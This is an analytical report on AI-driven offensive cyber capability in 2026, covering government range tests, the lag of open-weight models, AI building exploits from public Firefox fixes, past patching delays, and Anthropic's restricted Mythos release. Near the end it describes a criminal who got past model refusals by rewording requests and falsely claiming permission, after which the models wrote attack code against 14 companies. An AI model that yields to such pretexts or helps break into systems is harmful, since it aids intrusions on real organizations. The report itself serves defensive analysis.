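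The test results fit this pattern. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to gentic.news. That gain is large but not extraordinary. But GPT-5.5 was only the second model ever to finish The Last Ones, so GPT-5.4 had never finished it.

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was even sharper on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same two models, found smaller differences on single tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored near the maximum, so these tests could measure only a small improvement.

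Partial progress could have given defenders some warning. AISI records how many of the 32 steps each model completes, and earlier models got part of the way through The Last Ones before any model finished it. Anyone who counted only successful attacks would have found none until April. But even with partial scores, AISI did not know how soon a model would solve Zero Energy. The first premise of the gradualist argument, that each step in capability reveals the next danger, holds only loosely here, because defenders could see from weaker models what kind of danger was coming but not when it would arrive.

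Minor releases did not guarantee small gains in capability either. One new version raised the success rate on Zero Energy from 0% to 100%, and Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones without a change of name. The title of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) fairly describes the December result, even if the underlying skills had been improving for years.

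### How far behind open-weight models are

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, is close to what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. AISI published its first estimate of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It chose two strong open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from its competitor DeepSeek, and looked for the closed models that performed about as well.

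AISI used 70 separate tasks, from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, with ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

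That estimate makes V4-Pro look too strong. On the 32-step network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't a leader in hacking, so its gap there was more than seven months. AISI put less weight on the network results because it has few networks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking. It placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability. The gap was thus about four months in hacking and six in general ability, so an estimate based on general ability would have overstated how much time defenders had.

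Other tests found almost no gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, used the group's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3 was where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

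Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the newer estimate does not show that the gap has widened since July. Together, the results suggest that open-weight models catch up first on short, well-defined problems and later on whole attacks. For a defender worried about break-ins, six or seven months is probably the better guide. That is much longer than the 43 days organizations take to install patches, but too short for any defense that needs a year.

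A gap in months may also not show how close the models are in ability. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can manage tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best model can. The gap could change quickly. AISI had matched the open-weight models with closed ones from before April, and warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch estimated that even GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from early 2026.

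Publicly releasing a frontier model might shorten the gap. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment. If the researchers are right, each release gives society a chance to adapt but also gives competitors outputs to train on.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro ($12.50 versus $0.28 per task) on tasks that both always solved. AISI based these figures on advertised prices, so they partly reflect what each company chose to charge. Low prices help both an attacker, who can pay for dozens of attempts and needs only one to succeed, and a defender who wants to check thousands of programs.

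### From a published fix to a working attack

AI could shorten the time defenders have by speeding up attacks on flaws that already have a fix. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their public code before they send it to users in an update. The time between the two is called the patch gap. Attackers can study the fix during the gap to find the flaw, but this used to take considerable time and expertise.

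Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether a widely available open-weight model could now do this. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each version of the Firefox web browser came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working attack. They intended the setup to resemble an unskilled attacker with limited resources. The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. None of the companies that provided access to the model blocked the work.

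The experiment was less like an amateur's attack than those figures suggest. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, most of it on a realistic test environment and preliminary trials before the final attacks. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it in the October 27 release. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser, which failed, but they did not think this showed that Chrome was safe from better prompts or stronger models.

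Still, the experiment changes what counts as a fast update. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix waits seven days for the next update, and an attacker needs two days to build an attack from the fix. Even users who install every update at once are exposed for five days. An organization that takes another 43 days to install the update is exposed for 48 days.

Ament and colleagues recommended keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Secrecy may not help much. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relayed a developer's account of using AI agents to find a flaw before the public patch was available, knowing only roughly what it was about. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, attackers can start work before anyone publishes a fix. Installing fixes faster would help in either case. KBY Technologies' *NCSC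 AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC wanted organizations to patch within hours.

### Limits of the tests

Nobody was monitoring any of AISI's networks. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to intrusions. A real company might notice an attacker during a 15-hour run. Irregular found almost no progress in evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% on its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. Active defenders might therefore have stopped many of the attacks that succeeded in AISI's test, though no one has measured how many.

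The attackers also had better starting access than AISI intended because of a mistake in the network's setup, Zorz reports. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent patches. These problems make it harder to say how the models would do against a real company. They matter less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

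AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. The public version of Astra is harder to misuse. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But testing without safeguards is more useful for judging what comes later, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If the gap stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy would arrive around the middle of 2027.

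Some of AISI's testing choices made the models look weaker than they are. It used simple software to run them on the separate tasks and limited their tokens. It found that recent models would probably have got further on the simulated networks with more than 100 million tokens. It did not test how much better the models would do with a skilled human directing them. It also did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than it reported.

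It is harder to judge how well a few simulated networks represent real ones. Zero Energy was small and had no real users, no neglected old equipment, and none of the cloud services that most organizations depend on. A real network could be harder to attack because people are watching it, or easier because somebody forgot about an old server. Many attackers may not need the abilities that Zero Energy tested. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of them used new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A much weaker model may be dangerous to organizations that have left known flaws unfixed.

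## How well software defenders kept up before 2026

Organizations were leaving known software flaws unfixed long before AI could exploit them. For most of the past two decades the attackers were people, whose skill did not double every few months, so the record of those years gives a fair idea of how long defenders take when the threat is comparatively stable.

### Worms that arrived after the patch

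A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer, which struck on January 25, 2003, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no code for stealing or destroying data, but its traffic put cash machines out of service and made airlines cancel flights. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it spread too quickly for any human response to work.

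Only a defense already in place could have helped against the Slammer worm. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet* reported that some security experts thought it was complex to install. The flaw was also in a component that other companies built into their products, so some owners of those products probably did not know they were running it.

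WannaCry followed the same pattern in 2017, with worse results. Its attack code came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw. On May 12, WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding payment, and it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organizations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, limited the damage when he registered a web address that the worm checked before running, which happened to switch it off.

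| Worm | Patch released | Attack began | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 |
| WannaCry | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 |
| NotPetya | March 14, 2017 | June 27, 2017 | 105 |

NotPetya exploited the same flaw as WannaCry, 46 days after WannaCry made front-page news around the world. Many organizations had still not installed the patch despite that clear warning. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach machines that did have the patch, so slow patching explains only part of the damage.

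WannaCry is also an example of an adaptation buffer ending abruptly. One of the world's most capable intelligence agencies had kept the attack code to itself until it was leaked online, where anyone could download it. The patch came out 31 days before the leak and 59 days before the worm, but many defenders needed longer than that to install it.

Vendors changed how they delivered patches. In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on one fixed day a month so that administrators could plan for them. Attackers also know the date, however, and can start studying the patches that day. A large update to Windows XP in 2004 turned on the firewall by default and prompted owners to accept automatic updates. Google's Chrome browser, launched in 2008, installed updates automatically. After WannaCry, Microsoft patched even Windows XP, which it had stopped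 supporting three years earlier.

Worms that spread across the whole internet became rarer after the mid-2000s, probably partly because of firewalls and automatic updates. But criminals also learned that they could make more money by breaking in unnoticed than by releasing worms that attracted attention. The number of worms alone can't show how much of the decline came from better defenses and how much from this change in criminals' methods.

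### Whether software runs out of flaws

Slow patching would matter less if programs eventually had few flaws left. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender gains the advantage once it has found nearly all of them. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for signs that flaws were running out in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code to find out when each one first appeared.

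Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, too large a drop to put down to chance. But the fall was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. A statistical model suggested that they had found about 68% after 7.5 years, which would leave around 40 undiscovered. This estimate is rough, because the model was the only one of seven that fitted the data acceptably.

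OpenBSD was also a favorable case. Its developers had audited its security extensively before the period began, and Ozment and Schechter chose it because a less careful project would presumably do worse. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had examined four other operating systems and found no convincing decline in the rate of flaw discovery for three of them, including Windows NT. He could not rule out that people find flaws in a program at a constant rate for many years. Ozment and Schechter replied that his database did not reliably record when a flaw had first appeared. This is a serious problem for a study of how software ages, but it doesn't show that those three systems were improving.

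Both studies counted reports, which fall when flaws run out but also when fewer people look for them. Neither measured how hard people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The counts fit two explanations. There may always have been more flaws to find, so that the number of people working on fixes set the pace, or a run of new flaws may have drawn more people in.

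A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser, with 1,630 flaws. In both products, the number of flaws per line of code fell as the software aged, but new code was not reliably safer than old code had been when it was new. Developers usually had a patch ready on the day they disclosed a flaw. Much of the remaining delay was therefore in users installing patches, but the study had no data on when they did so.

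*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long each flaw had existed before it was fixed, a measure that depends less on how many people are searching for flaws. Across 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects, the average was about four years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The overall average rose over time, mainly because the code was getting older.

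The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw that had survived for ten years was about as likely to be found in the next year as one that had survived for two. With an average lifetime of four years, about 8% of flaws would last more than a decade. A program that nobody has broken in a long time may therefore still contain old flaws that a better search would find.

Better search tools had also helped less than one might expect. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, are good at finding errors in how the program handles memory. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of these errors, though they called for more research. AI may do better, since it can reason about what the code is meant to do, but the record gives no reason to assume that a new tool will quickly find all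 the remaining errors.

Programmers find ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, because the obvious ones come first. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested whether the same is true of flaws that attackers can use. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows and Firefox, and compared the time from release to the first publicly reported flaw with the time from the first to the second. The first flaw took longer in 62% of releases, a pattern they called the honeymoon effect. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days.

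The effect is smaller than it sounds, because even if flaws turned up at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait between the first and second about half the time. Many of the 700 releases were also minor versions of the same product. But if flaws had been found in a rush soon after release, the first wait would have been the longer one in well under half of cases. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected an earlier version, so it was not an obvious new mistake. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers need time to learn a program, and that they need less time when it reuses old code.

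If this explanation is right, new software is safer at first partly because attackers need time to learn how it works. An AI system that can read an entire program in an afternoon may not need 110 days. Defenders could use the same system before release, when attackers don't yet have the program, which would give them a larger advantage than most they have had.

Together these studies only modestly support the hope that flaws will run out. Old code gets safer if people keep fixing its flaws and otherwise leave it alone. But new code brings new flaws, and even in OpenBSD, whose developers are cautious, 39% of the code at the end of the 7.5 years was new or altered.

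### Patching in 2025

The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the American telecommunications company Verizon, gives the most detailed picture of patching just before the 2026 models. It summarizes more than 22,000 data breaches from a reporting year that ran from November 2024 to October 2025. In 31% of breaches, the attacker's first step was to exploit a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Stolen passwords, previously the most common way in, fell to 13%.

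Patching got worse in the same year. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used. Organizations have the most reason to fix these flaws, but they completely fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blamed the growing number of vulnerabilities. The median organization had 16 known exploited vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives figures from Qualys, the security company that supplied much of Verizon's patching data. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. Between 2024 and 2025, instances of known exploited vulnerabilities rose from 296 million to 527 million. The share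 still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%, after two years of improvement.

Defenders did more additional work than these percentages suggest. They closed about 343 million instances within 28 days in 2025, up 59% from about 216 million in 2024. But the total number of instances grew by 78%, so the number still open at 28 days more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. The queue models predict this kind of backlog when arrivals outpace repairs. Some of the increase may be due only to Qualys scanning more machines. Verizon's count for the median organization grew by a little under half, which is probably a better guide to the extra work each organization faced.

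Alex Pinto, lead author on Verizon's report, said that defenders had reached "the speed of light" and that patching faster was now "impossible," according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The evidence for a limit is that the median time to close a single instance stayed at nine days while the other figures changed. (Verizon's 43 days is longer because the last machine takes much longer to patch than the typical one.) The steady median shows that organizations did not speed up, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. Abbasi describes a minority that patched likely targets before CISA listed them. They fixed 63.7 million instances this way in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, but the total load grew faster, so their share fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. He proposes letting software install fixes without waiting for human approval. Qualys sells tools for this, but the argument does follow from the figures.

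Verizon's researchers and its press release differ on how much AI contributed to the change. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blamed the patching workload more than AI. The press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), emphasized that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The researchers' account fits this period better, because the data predate the strongest hacking models and less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined used uncommon techniques. But faster attackers and slower patching would both raise the share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw, so the 31% figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

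Defenders had been gaining for two years, but they were falling behind before AI-assisted discovery of flaws became common. The 43-day median is for flaws that attackers were already using. Half of these took longer to patch, and many machines would still have been vulnerable to a worm like WannaCry, which arrived 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited.

### Cryptography, where the warning lasted years

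Cryptographers usually get much more notice. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint. If someone can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the harmful one.

In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a way to find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 steps. Trial and error would take about 2^80, around 2,000 times as many. Even 2^69 steps was more computation than anyone had publicly carried out, so the break was only theoretical. But everyone then knew roughly how much computing power an attacker would need and could watch the price of that power fall.

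The web had 12 years' notice to replace SHA-1 and did so with only weeks to spare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and later allowed some use until the end of 2013. The companies that issue security certificates for websites stopped using it in new ones at the start of 2016, and Chrome and Firefox began rejecting the remaining certificates in early 2017. On February 23 of that year, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first real collision, two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. Other uses of SHA-1 lasted longer, and in 2022 NIST set the end of 2030 as the deadline for removing the last of them.

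A long warning helps only if defenders act on it. Researchers found collisions in an older hash function, MD5, in 2004, and in 2008 another team used them to forge a website certificate. In 2012, Microsoft still relied on MD5 in one neglected licensing system, which the makers of the spyware Flame used to forge a Microsoft signature and pass Flame off as a Windows update.

Two AI-assisted discoveries in 2026 show how much the response to a flaw depends on whether the method is already in use. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.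 HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). No one had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to replace.

RSA is a much older method for encryption and signatures, and its strength depends on the length of its keys. NIST allowed federal agencies to sign with 1024-bit keys only until the end of 2013, but some old systems still use them. In November 2026, Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found the two weaknesses within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many 1024-bit keys at once. No designer can withdraw RSA, so each owner has to find and replace the old keys, sometimes in devices whose makers no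 longer exist.

SHA-1 is the strongest software example of gradual progress giving defenders time, because a partial break gave a measurable warning and people used the time. HAWK had no comparable warning. It had survived expert review, but was withdrawn within a day of the attack's publication. If AI often finds attacks this way, cryptographers can't count on getting the 12 years they had with SHA-1, and testing a method before anyone deploys it becomes much more valuable.

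### Who installs the fix

In these cases, fixes spread fastest when a few organizations could install them for everyone. Four or five browser makers could make almost the whole web give up SHA-1 by rejecting the old certificates. By contrast, a hospital with an old database server has to learn about each patch, check that it won't disrupt other equipment, and find a time to restart the server. Thousands of other owners have to do the same, and a worm can infect the servers of those who are slow to patch.

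Moving to cloud services shifts some of this work to the provider, which can repair its own software in a day, but customers still have to fix their own account settings. Verizon examined the cloud accounts of outside suppliers and found that only 23% of the companies had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months.

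Central updating also lets one mistake or one intruder affect many computers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Such incidents give owners reason to test patches before installing them, even though the delay leaves them exposed.

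It is hard to say how much of the difference in speed comes from central updating. The companies that do it best, such as Google, are also rich and employ large security teams. Patching also disrupts some systems more than others, since a browser can restart in seconds but a factory may have to stop production. Separating these causes would require comparing the same product across similar organizations, with the vendor installing the patches in some and the owners installing them in the rest.

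## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and what followed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 50 organizations, including makers of operating systems and other widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. The restricted release was an attempt to give defenders an adaptation buffer, and enough of the results are public to compare that buffer with the time defenders needed.

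### Who received the head start

Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the think tank IAPS. IAPS observed that the known partners were mainly large technology companies. The program seemed to leave out manufacturers such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose equipment runs power grids and water plants. Operators of this equipment are slow to patch it. In one survey of 150 respondents, only 15% of organizations installed patches at least monthly.

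IAPS was also unsure how much of the help would reach open-source maintainers, many of them unpaid, whose code commercial products depend on. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Anthropic's previous best model, so outside researchers were unlikely to pay to use it on projects that offered little or no reward. The organizations that received the head start were mostly those already best equipped to use it.

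IAPS also estimated that the head start could end by November 2026, or sooner. Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in general ability, so adversaries could have a model as good as Mythos Preview by then.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 97 patches

Anthropic published its first results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it published counts at each stage for these.

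| Open-source flaws as of May 22 | All severities | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects as "disclosed". This meant that Anthropic had reported them to the projects' maintainers, not to the public.

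Maintainers had received reports of about 7% of the suspected flaws and had patched about 6% of those. The first figure was low because Anthropic or one of six outside security firms normally had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report first. They had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had estimated. If the rest were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

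Some maintainers asked for the findings without these checks, and Anthropic sent 1,129 that way. This saved Anthropic time but left the maintainers to work out which reports were right.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that researchers conventionally give a developer before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so the count missed those fixes. Anthropic's reports were also adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". Maintainers were dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

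Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. The requests to slow the reporting also fit the queue models. Slower reporting gives maintainers some relief, but the flaws stay in the software, where anyone else with a good enough tool can find them.

### Why companies fixed their own code faster

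Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The 271 fixes were almost three times the number of patches Anthropic had counted across the 281 open-source projects. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available.

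Anthropic attributed much of the difference to who owned the code. A company that scans its own program can assign the repair to paid employees who know it well, without writing a report for a stranger or agreeing on a publication date. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and require both steps. But Firefox is open source too, so the advantage seems to come from having staff rather than keeping the code private.

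Mozilla can also send its fixes straight to users through automatic updates, which few open-source projects can do. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, and built an attack that could forge security certificates. A forged certificate would make a fake bank website look genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers patched the library, but a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer puts the new version into an update and somebody installs it.

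Maintainers then got some help. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026), which funds work on the PHP programming language, announced a grant to set up a security team. In June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced a program, run with the security company Trail of Bits, in which security engineers reviewed AI findings before passing them on and helped write the patches. On the same day, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, along with tools to automate patching from start to finish.

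Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects after one week. Trail of Bits had cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers to get that result, which helps explain why it looks fast next to Glasswing's 97 patches. The proposed changes also don't protect anyone until maintainers accept them. The program shows that skilled people can speed up repairs and that AI had not yet removed the need for their work.

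### Doubts about the numbers

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the program "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and thought there was "something fishy" about the data. He also objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but the secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check its totals.

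A few days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supported Schneier. It separated finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working method of attack. On tests that mostly measured exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

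The data transfer program curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. If attackers could find most of the same flaws with models they already had, the restricted release gave defenders a head start more by delaying the development of exploits than by delaying the discovery of flaws.

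In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public ledger of findings with the company's other figures. By then, Anthropic was claiming 26,153 suspected flaws, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it carefully enough. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in how people judge rival sources.

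The audit also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way. The model was overestimating severity. Anthropic's own reviewers had already downgraded more than a third of the flaws they checked in May.

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of assessed findings were real, since the ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, because the withdrawals were 9% of the ledger, about what one would expect if Anthropic's figure were correct. With 2,096 reports still open, it was too early to tell whether the figure was right.

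Another 18 findings in the ledger had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. This shows that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and attackers could have found them too.

Maintainers were slow to fix the flaws, whichever count of fixes is right. By September, the 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic had reported by May 22. Even if all 421 claimed fixes came from those first 1,596 reports, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of them. The dashboard's figures imply around 90 fixes a month since May. At that rate, maintainers would need about another 20 months to clear the reports already sent, not counting the more than 23,000 suspected flaws that were not yet in the ledger.

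### Attacks in the first half of 2026

Recorded attacks did not rise as sharply as the number of discovered flaws in the first half of 2026. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities newly known to have been exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, similar to the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

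Flaws discovered with AI were no more likely to be attacked than others. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Only one of the 126 published vulnerabilities it traced to Glasswing was known to have been exploited. Garrity warned that these were early figures, because evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

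However, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The median can fall because attackers exploit new flaws faster or because they start using fewer old ones. The number of attacks in the first 31 days held steady, which suggests that faster use of new flaws was not the main cause.

IAPS cited a much more alarming chart, in which the average time from a flaw's publication to an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. If the chart groups flaws by when they were published, the latest figure is bound to look short, because a count made in late April can't include a flaw from early April that attackers will first use in July. VulnCheck grouped flaws by when evidence of an attack appeared, which avoids this problem.

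The attack data and the steep improvement in AISI's tests can both be accurate. Few attackers could have had anything as capable as Mythos Preview during those six months. Even GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, fell short of it. The test networks also had no active defenders, and AISI said only that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security.

Many criminals also did not need a better model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) described a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He often gave only vague instructions, and the models worked out which weaknesses to try and wrote the attack code. The models flagged ten violations of the rules in more than 1,000 sessions. He then reworded his requests and said he had permission to test the systems.

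VulnCheck's main count could miss this kind of change because it counts exploited flaws, not victims. In late April, attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting. Shadowserver (2026), which monitors attacks on the internet, estimated that they had compromised at least 44,000 servers, but these attacks would add only one to a count of exploited flaws. If AI mainly helps criminals attack more organizations through already known flaws, the harm could grow a great deal while the number of exploited flaws barely changes.

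### How long the head start lasted

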